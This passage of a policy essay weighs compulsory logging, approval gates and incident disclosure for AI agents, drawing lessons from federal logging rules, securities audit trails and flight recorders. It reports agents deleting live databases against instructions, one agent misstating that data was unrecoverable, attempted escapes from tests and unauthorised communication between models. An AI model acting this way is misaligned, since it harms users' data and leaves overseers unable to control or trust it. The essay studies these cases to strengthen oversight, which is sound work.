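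Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or worse severity. At one minute per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 77 years of full-time work. Some automated review is unavoidable at this scale, and a company should report how often its review misses incidents planted to test it.

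Reading the records is also not enough if nobody acts on them. Casar notes that an OpenAI team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated it. Anthropic now has software that blocks an attempted escape from a test before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal reports that when Anthropic tested its newer measures on the cases in its October report, they blocked every one. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

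Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Anthropic didn't release the logs Casar had asked for, and Casar objected that without them nobody else could test the company's claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. The company said it planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. That could be a reasonable compromise if METR can choose which records to examine.

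Logging may also stop when a safeguard is turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case involving contractors' chats rather than agents, in which one setting disabled both the blocking software and its logging. An auditor who searched the log for unblocked requests would have found nothing. Companies should control blocking and logging with separate settings and log any change to either.

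### Two deleted databases

In the two incidents with coding agents, by contrast, the victims noticed quickly. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission.

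The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but he tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, and the backups stored with it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting company, Railway. Railway later recovered the data.

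Better logs wouldn't have prevented either deletion, and an alert is of little use when the damage takes nine seconds. An approval gate would have worked in both cases if the database or hosting service had enforced it. Lemkin had given an instruction to ask first, but nothing enforced it. For PocketOS, the gate belonged on Railway's side, because any program with the right credential could have sent the same request.

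Railway instead changed its system to delay such deletions so that a customer can reverse them. For many actions, this kind of delay may be better than a gate, because it doesn't depend on a tired person noticing a dangerous command and it also protects against human mistakes. But it can't work for an email that someone has already read.

The incidents also show that an agent's own account is weak evidence. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data was recoverable. Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation and published its reply, which listed the rules it had broken. But the model wrote that reply after the event, and it doesn't establish why the agent sent the request.

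### The 2021 order on federal logs

The US government has already tried compulsory logging on a large scale. In late 2020, the public learned that hackers had entered federal agencies through a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds. Gaps in the agencies' logs made the damage hard to assess. In August 2021, OMB responded with memorandum M-21-31, which specified what agencies had to log and required them to keep most of it searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18.

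The memorandum set out four levels of logging, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies two years to reach the top. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 23 agencies and reported in December 2023 that only three had reached the advanced level by that August. Another three were at the basic level, and the other 17 were below it.

The agencies blamed a shortage of skilled staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information. These problems suggest that a legal duty to log achieves little if the organisation has nobody to build the system or read the logs, but they are not good reasons to abandon logging. OMB's 2026 replacement cut both retention periods by at least half.

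Detailed logs helped expose a 2023 hack in which attackers linked to China read e-mail at several organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The State Department was the first victim to notice, because it had paid Microsoft for a more expensive service that logged access to individual e-mails and its staff had written an alert for unusual access. Many other customers didn't have those logs. Microsoft later gave more of them the same data at no extra charge.

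The State Department's alert mattered as much as its logs, so it would be wrong to credit M-21-31 with this success. The Medicare portal's operator also had logs, but nobody there noticed the breach for almost three months.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American securities regulators needed a different kind of record, one that followed an order from one company to another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Regulators had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers, and took almost five months to produce their final report.

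In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. The trail tracks each order for shares or options from creation through any changes and transfers to a trade or cancellation. Brokers have to use set formats and keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of NIST's. These requirements are much stricter than any that now apply to AI agents in general.

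SEC staff used the database to study the 2021 surge in GameStop's share price and to uncover an alleged $47 million scheme in which one trader tipped off another about an employer's upcoming trades. Matching those trades over several years would have been much harder with separate records.

But it was late and expensive. Exchanges were supposed to start reporting in 2017 and large brokers in 2018, but the first contractor fell behind. A FINRA subsidiary took over in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the central database to cost at most about $55 million a year to run. By 2024 the annual budget was close to $250 million.

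Even that was a small part of the expected cost. In 2016 the SEC estimated that all firms together would spend about $1.7 billion a year, including the work of producing the data. Storage prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a logging rule that requires thousands of companies to change their software.

The SEC has since cut the system back. In February 2025 it stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, largely because so much personal data in one place would attract hackers. In July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's method of dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers. To save money, the SEC later relaxed some requirements for processing and storing the data.

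For agents, the identifiers and the common format look more worth copying than the central database. Companies that share identifiers but keep their own records would avoid much of the cost and the privacy risk. But a supervisor couldn't search everyone's records for a pattern that no single company had noticed.

### Flight recorders

A flight recorder has a much narrower task than either of those systems. American rules specify 88 measurements for large airliners built since August 2002, including speed, altitude and heading. They cover both what the pilots did with the controls and how the control surfaces on the wings and tail then moved, so an investigator can separate a pilot's command from the aircraft's response. An agent's log similarly needs to separate the action the model proposed from the command that ran.

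The data recorder keeps the last 25 hours, but on many American airliners the separate cockpit sound recorder has kept only the last two. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the sound recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. Congress has since required 25-hour sound recorders. Even a well-run system with a fixed retention period can lose evidence if nobody stops deletion after an incident.

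Rules on who may use the recordings matter as much as the equipment. Under the international convention on civil aviation, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, doesn't regulate airlines and can't fine them. It can't publish cockpit audio, but it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, doesn't use cockpit audio to penalise pilots.

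These protections make crews more willing to accept the recorders and give investigators less reason to defend a regulator's earlier decisions. Many airlines also analyse recorded data from ordinary flights to find problems before a crash instead of only after one. The American regulator has agreed not to use such data for most penalties.

Even an excellent record can't ensure that anyone acts on it in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The data recorder showed that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and investigators published this finding a month after the crash. Regulators let the model keep flying, and in March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same system activated, killing 157 people.

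### Where the comparison with agents fails

A regulator can list the measurements an airliner must record because the important ones are the same on every flight. An agent, however, might pay an invoice in one run and edit a program in the next. A fixed list could still work for a few kinds of action, such as payments and deletions, but it would work badly for the text an agent reads, which can be almost anything and often contains personal information.

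Plane crashes are also hard to miss, whereas the false tip went to a spam folder and the Medicare portal kept working. If companies examined agents' logs only after obvious accidents, the way crash investigators use a flight recorder, they would not have opened the logs in either case. They need something closer to airlines' routine analysis of flight data, but for far more agent runs than there are flights.

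Independent evidence is also harder to get. An airline normally can't edit a flight recorder before investigators collect it, but an AI developer or deployer usually controls its own logs. In the incidents above, Anthropic and OpenAI ran the agents, held the transcripts, decided what to search for and wrote the first accounts. OpenAI's mistake about the credentials may have been innocent, but the Australian government had reason to want its own evidence.

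Aviation's promise not to use records for punishment would also be hard to apply to agents. Such a promise seems sensible for near-misses, which it may encourage companies to report. But someone who loses money to an agent may need the same log to win compensation. American aviation law partly deals with this by allowing courts to order the release of cockpit recordings under strict conditions. For agents, a rule could protect honest reports to a safety investigator while leaving the underlying logs available to courts.

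Officials already want faster reporting. After Anthropic's October disclosures, a Federal Trade Commission spokesman said that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents" and that the process was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator in response to the Medicare breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have addressed the 29 days after OpenAI discovered the breach, but not the 55 days before. It could also give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

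## The case for and against compulsory requirements

Outside finance and the EU's high-risk uses, most rules on agents' records and approvals are voluntary. Many of the arguments for and against making them compulsory appear in comments on NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments. NIST wanted advice on voluntary guidelines, so the comments bear on a possible law only indirectly.

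### Four duties a law could impose

A law could require any of the following:

- Ability to log: an agent's software must be able to record what the agent does.
- Content and format: the log must contain particular information, such as the approver of a payment, in a form that outsiders can read.
- Approval gates: a person must approve certain actions before they happen.
- Disclosure: the company must show its records to auditors or regulators, either routinely or after an incident.

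A company could meet one of these duties and fail at the others. For example, it could buy an agent with excellent logging but switch the logging off, or keep perfect logs but never show them to anyone.

Arguments about one kind of requirement don't easily transfer to another. Users of one coding agent approve almost all of its prompts, which is a reason to doubt compulsory approval gates but has no bearing on whether a payment log should include the account number. Privacy is a serious objection to requiring particular log contents or disclosure, but hardly an objection to requiring that software be able to log.

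Industry groups and their critics disagree more about who should specify logging than about logging itself. TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, opposes "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements" but wants robust logging to support audits. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, says effective systems must log agents' reasoning and actions comprehensively. Anthropic (2026) lists audit logs among the established practices that deployers can use, and argues against prescriptive technical mandates.

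The easiest requirement to justify is probably that agents be able to log their activities. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to do this automatically, which nobody can do with a human employee.

### Why voluntary records may fall short

Outsiders bear part of the harm agents cause. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) warns that failures in power grids, vehicles and communication networks can cause cascading outages and injure the public. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on records that mainly help other people. This argument is weaker for the invoice agent, because the company would normally still owe the supplier 48,000 euros and so has a good reason to find out where the money went. It is stronger for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which did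 little harm to the agent's operator.

Records can also incriminate the company that keeps them. Mallah (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, argues in *NIST RFI Response* that organisations have systematic incentives not to disclose incidents. Those incentives can also affect what they record.

Whether a company wants good records depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose ten customers each claim 10,000 euros for damage by a company's AI agent, and the company was at fault in four of the cases. If the customers have to prove fault, the company may pay nothing without a log, but would pay 40,000 euros with a complete one. If the court presumes fault whenever the log is missing, the company pays 100,000 euros without a log and 40,000 euros with a complete one.

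Anthropic is more optimistic about the market. It says large enterprises and regulated industries need security guarantees before they will use agents for sensitive work, and that AI companies are responding to that demand. This is a good argument for customers who can negotiate, but it doesn't apply to the operator of a website that somebody else's agent breaks into.

Auditors also can't easily compare logs that use different fields and identifiers. TechNet complains that vendors identify agents in different ways, which makes auditing inconsistent and incident response harder. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, three other respondents (Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET) called standards for logging and monitoring underdeveloped. US and allied cybersecurity agencies also list inadequate logging as a risk in their guidance because it complicates audits and compliance, according to Crowell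 & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*.

A common log format could emerge without a law. Anthropic notes that much of the industry adopted the Model Context Protocol within months of its release in late 2024, faster than a formal standards process could have achieved. But companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it let their products connect to others. A common log format would mainly benefit auditors, investigators and injured people, so companies have less reason to agree on one.

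The last premise is that adding records costs more after an accident than before one. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, predicts that without mature security frameworks the use of agents will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach "forces a disruptive correction". It adds that investigations are difficult without audit trails because an agent may act differently every time it runs.

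This is a strong argument for recording a few important facts early, but a weaker one for starting with an elaborate system. The Consolidated Audit Trail, for example, cost far more to run than the SEC had expected.

Better records could also make people more willing to use agents. Two industry coalitions warn that trust in purchases by agents will erode without strong accountability, Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They want durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

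None of this shows that a law should require approval gates. The argument for gates is that some actions are irreversible, so a record made afterwards comes too late. Mallah and CCIA, who disagree about much else, both want people to authorise irreversible actions. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, gave NIST the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

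### Objections and replies

**The technology is too new.** The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported body for developers of the most advanced models, calls agent security a nascent field and supports voluntary guidelines. Anthropic says rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. Collins (2025) reports on a paper by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, which wants governments to adapt existing frameworks to agents and encourage open, industry-led protocols. Dille's MeriTalk report on the same paper quotes ITI's Courtney Lang as saying "We're still learning about the impacts of agentic AI".

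The objection is right about protocols and attribute names, since OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development and NCCoE is still collecting comments on agent identity. The objection is much less convincing about the basic facts of a payment. Companies needed to know who approved a payment, how much it was and which account received it long before AI agents existed, and they will still need to know after the software changes. ITI doesn't oppose every requirement, since in the same paper it urges policymakers to enforce transparency throughout the AI supply chain.

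**Fixed formats become outdated.** CCIA wants the government to define safety outcomes and let industry choose the methods, an approach it compares to performance-based rules in aviation. For logs, such a rule might require a company to be able to show, within five working days, who authorised a payment, what the approver saw and where the account number came from. An inspector could check compliance by picking a payment, whatever format the company used.

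A rule that sets an outcome seems better than one that lists attribute names, but it has drawbacks. Two companies could comply and still keep incompatible logs. A small company may also prefer a checklist, because it can follow one without hiring an expert to decide whether its own method is good enough. A law could set the outcome and treat a recognised standard as one way to meet it, as the EU does with harmonised standards.

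**Small companies would bear high costs relative to their size.** If a logging rule cost every company 20,000 euros a year, that would be 2% of turnover for a company with sales of 1 million euros and 0.002% for one with sales of 1 billion. ACT, which represents app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock out small developers. TechNet has a similar concern about identity schemes that depend on expensive certificates or proprietary registries.

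Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but don't think it is a major problem yet, because the companies lobbying NIST sell many different parts of an agent system and none dominates. They worry more that NIST could choose one company's design for agent identity, which every competitor would then have to build around.

A law could reduce the cost by requiring the vendor to build the logging. A small company would then have to leave the logging on, keep the records and name someone who can retrieve them. This seems manageable, since storage for 2,000 actions a day costs little. The vendor would presumably pass on some of the cost, but spread it over all its customers.

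**Logging enables surveillance.** *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers that show which agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It describes versions of each that differ in how informative and intrusive they are, and discusses the implications for privacy and the concentration of power. Logs could concentrate power even if they contained no names, because a regulator or cloud company that received every agent's logs could still learn a great deal about its rivals or critics.

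Mallah replies that privacy should constrain the design of monitoring rather than prevent it. That is reasonable if the law itself contains the constraint. A duty to record consequential actions and hand over the relevant records after an incident is far less intrusive than a live feed to the government. Much of the surveillance risk comes from prompts and documents, so a compulsory minimum could require references to most of them rather than their contents.

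**Routine approvals give false assurance.** Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue", in which users click through prompts out of habit. NIST compares it to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. It argues that people who approve without thinking undermine the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. George Mason University (2026) says that most deployments treat human oversight as a compliance checkbox.

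This objection has the strongest support of the five, including from the experiments with coding agents. But it applies only to approval gates, and mainly to broad ones. Mallah would require authorisation for actions that are irreversible "or externally-facing", which could include every e-mail to a customer. CCIA would limit the requirement to consequential actions such as financial transfers and system changes. CCIA's narrower scope is better, because a manager who has to approve hundreds of routine e-mails is less likely to notice a bad payment.

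George Mason University's brief recommends that companies specify in advance how each review will work, including what happens if the reviewer is unavailable. A law that requires an approval gate could also require these specifications and tests that use planted errors.

### Where a threshold could lie

A law that covered every agent would burden people who use one to sort photographs. Several respondents listed factors for deciding how much security an agent needs, and a legislature could adapt them. Mallah uses autonomy, scope of authority, potential impact and deployment environment. Hayum and colleagues list ten factors, including permitted actions, isolation, reversibility, logging and human checkpoints. Anthropic says the right level of protection depends on what the agent can access and do.

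| Factor | Possible test | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised steps | Number of tool calls since a person last approved an action | A thousand calls can be harmless searches, while a single call can delete a database |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can fully undo the action within a day | The answer may depend on another company's system |
| Money at stake | Largest payment, and largest weekly total, that the agent can make | Misses harm without a price, such as a false accusation |
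| Access to critical systems | Permission to change the settings of a power grid, hospital or telephone network | Someone has to keep a list of critical systems |
| Sector | Whether a bank, health or other supervisor already oversees the company | Identical agents face different rules in different companies |

The number of steps is probably the worst measure of autonomy to use alone, although it is the most obvious. A company could combine fifty operations in one script and count them as a single step, or add a pointless approval every ten steps to restart the count.

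Reversibility is closer to what matters. Hayum and colleagues contrast draft e-mails and pending code changes, which people can undo, with money transfers and deleted data. Leaks are harder to classify, because reading a file changes nothing but sending its contents to an outsider can't be undone. Companies can sometimes make an action reversible, as Railway did when it began to delay deletions.

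The case for special treatment is clearest for critical systems, and some in industry agree that these need more attention. ITI asked NIST for more guidance on AI that monitors and controls critical infrastructure, including how it should fail safely, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0*. A sector rule is the easiest to enforce because a supervisor already knows which companies it covers. But it would not cover an unregulated wholesaler, whose payments agent can lose as much money as a bank's.

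The best trigger for a logging duty is probably the agent's permissions. The company knows them before the agent starts work, and an inspector can check them without reading a million log entries. The duty could apply if an agent is able to do any one of the following:

- make payments above a set amount, individually or in total over a week
- permanently delete or disclose other people's data
- enter into contracts or make official statements on the company's behalf
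- change a critical system

The words "any one" matter because, under a points system, an agent with excellent monitoring, isolation and identity controls could score well overall even if it could send unlimited money to any account. Hayum and colleagues give a related warning that weakness in one factor can undermine strength in another.

An approval gate shouldn't exempt a company from the logging duty. Otherwise a company could avoid keeping records simply by appointing a manager who approves everything.

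### A coding assistant, the invoice agent and a firm run by agents

The table below applies each duty to three cases. The coding assistant works in a sandbox, where it can't reach live systems. In the third case, agents buy stock, set prices and answer customers for an online shop with two human directors.

| Duty | Coding assistant | Invoice agent | Firm run mostly by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to log | Reasonable, since the vendor builds it once | Reasonable | Essential for every agent |
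| Content and format | No compulsory fields | Exact payment order, source of the account number, approver, bank reference | The same for all consequential actions, with identifiers that link the agents to one another and to a person |
| Approval gates | None inside the sandbox | Large payments and changed bank details | Large contracts, higher spending limits, wider permissions and additional agents |
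| Disclosure | After an incident that harms outsiders | The same, plus access for the company's auditor | The same, plus regular independent audits |

Developers already keep code in version-control software, which records every change and lets them reverse it, so compulsory log fields would add little for the coding assistant. That would no longer hold if the assistant got a password for the live database. Anthropic says that a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can write to production systems. A law could account for this difference by using a test based on permissions instead of exempting "coding assistants" as a category.

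Compulsory record contents are easiest to justify for the invoice agent because the company already has to keep accounts, the fields are few, and the bank has its own record of each payment. The case for a compulsory approval gate is weaker because the company usually bears the loss itself. A law could reasonably let the company set the approval threshold and require it to record its choice.

The third case is the hardest. If the shop's agents take 20,000 actions a day and each director can properly review 100, people will check 1% of the actions. CCIA accepts that real-time confirmation may be impractical for more autonomous systems, and says that people must then keep ultimate accountability through later review and clear authority to stop the system. Mallah objects that a company may keep the authority to shut its agents down but become unable to use it, because its staff no longer know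 how to do the work. The directors might be unable to run the shop for even a day without the agents.

For such a firm, approval gates make most sense on changes to the agents' own powers. Mallah would cap the number of new agents an agent may create and require a person to authorise any more. Mallah also argues that monitoring software must be able to stop agents itself, because an alert to a human can come too late. The directors could then set weekly limits on spending and refunds, and software could enforce them on every action.

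Records matter more here because there are few human witnesses. In an ordinary shop, an investigator can ask the buyer why a supplier changed. Here the logs may be almost the only evidence, and the company under investigation controls them. This is the best argument for a compulsory second record outside the agents' control and for an independent auditor. MeriTalk quotes Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure as saying that auditors need to know what AI models did once deployed and how they changed over time. Wright also recommends locked-down copies of logs, though his company presumably has a commercial interest in storing them.

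### Alternatives to a mandate

Mallah considers clear liability the most effective way to get companies to adopt security practices. This may not require a new law, since authorities could confirm that existing rules on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud cover harm done by agents. Companies could then choose whatever records and gates reduce their risk most cheaply.

But liability works only if the injured person can prove what happened, and the proof is often in the company's log. Courts could count a missing log against the company, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does in some consumer cases. Liability also achieves little if the company has no assets, which could easily be true of a firm with two directors and rented agents. Mallah points to an Ohio bill that would stop companies from using underfunded AI subsidiaries to avoid responsibility.

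Procurement rules have support from both sides. CCIA wants the US government to use its buying power to promote secure systems, and Mallah wants minimum security requirements for agents that federal agencies buy. Such rules can be quicker to change than a statute, and vendors may sell the same product to everyone. But the rules don't control how private customers set up the product, so those customers could still switch off logging that comes as standard.

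Contracts suit customers with bargaining power. A bank can refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor supplies full logs and promises to help with investigations, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's terms. People who aren't customers, such as the owner of a hacked website, have no contract to rely on.

Insurers could require logs and gates before they cover an agent, and charge less for good ones. To set a fair price, they need to know how often agents cause losses, but companies often keep incidents quiet. Some insurers may prefer to exclude AI altogether. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) cites a wave of such exclusions, though The Box Commons builds credentials for agents and so has a stake in the problem. Compulsory incident reports could make insurance work better by supplying data on losses, so mandates and insurance are partly complementary.

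Certification would let an independent body check an agent before customers buy it. Al-Refai and colleagues propose a framework like the graded certification used in aviation and car safety, which requires stronger evidence when a failure would be more dangerous. This would suit an agent that controls part of a power grid, but it suits general office agents less well because vendors update them often and each customer connects them to different tools. Certification can also become the expensive barrier that TechNet fears.

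These alternatives are all less voluntary than they sound. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that a published NIST standard is likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to be included in procurement and insurance requirements. This may be worse for small firms than a law, because a legislature can exempt them, while insurers have no obligation to do so.

The alternatives are most convincing for the invoice agent, where the company, its bank and its insurer all have money at stake and can bargain with one another. They work less well for disclosure, because a company gains little by reporting an incident nobody else has noticed, and no single company can see the pattern across the industry. Mallah therefore wants mandatory but lightweight reports from organisations above a certain capability or scale, modelled on cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure. CCIA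 warns that compulsory public disclosure could show attackers a model's weaknesses, a risk that confidential reports to a regulator would largely avoid.

### Prospects in the US and Britain

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but notes that it would still need President Trump's signature. That could be hard to get. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, he had told reporters that guardrails were acceptable if they didn't leave the US far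 behind China.

Of the four duties, incident reporting probably has the best chance of becoming law. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia, and a narrow reporting rule wouldn't require Congress to settle any technical format. Compulsory log fields or approval gates for ordinary businesses look much less likely. Congress could still learn a lot by subpoenaing logs, but only if companies have kept them.

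Britain is starting with an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first three could support approval gates, incident reports and access for auditors, respectively. Independent checks would also need adequate records, so the negotiators would do well to include a minimum standard for record-keeping.

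Even if the G20 agrees, its members would probably have to pass their own laws before the principles bound any company. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before the dedicated British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. Britain is therefore unlikely to impose a general duty to keep agent logs until the G20 talks have made some progress.
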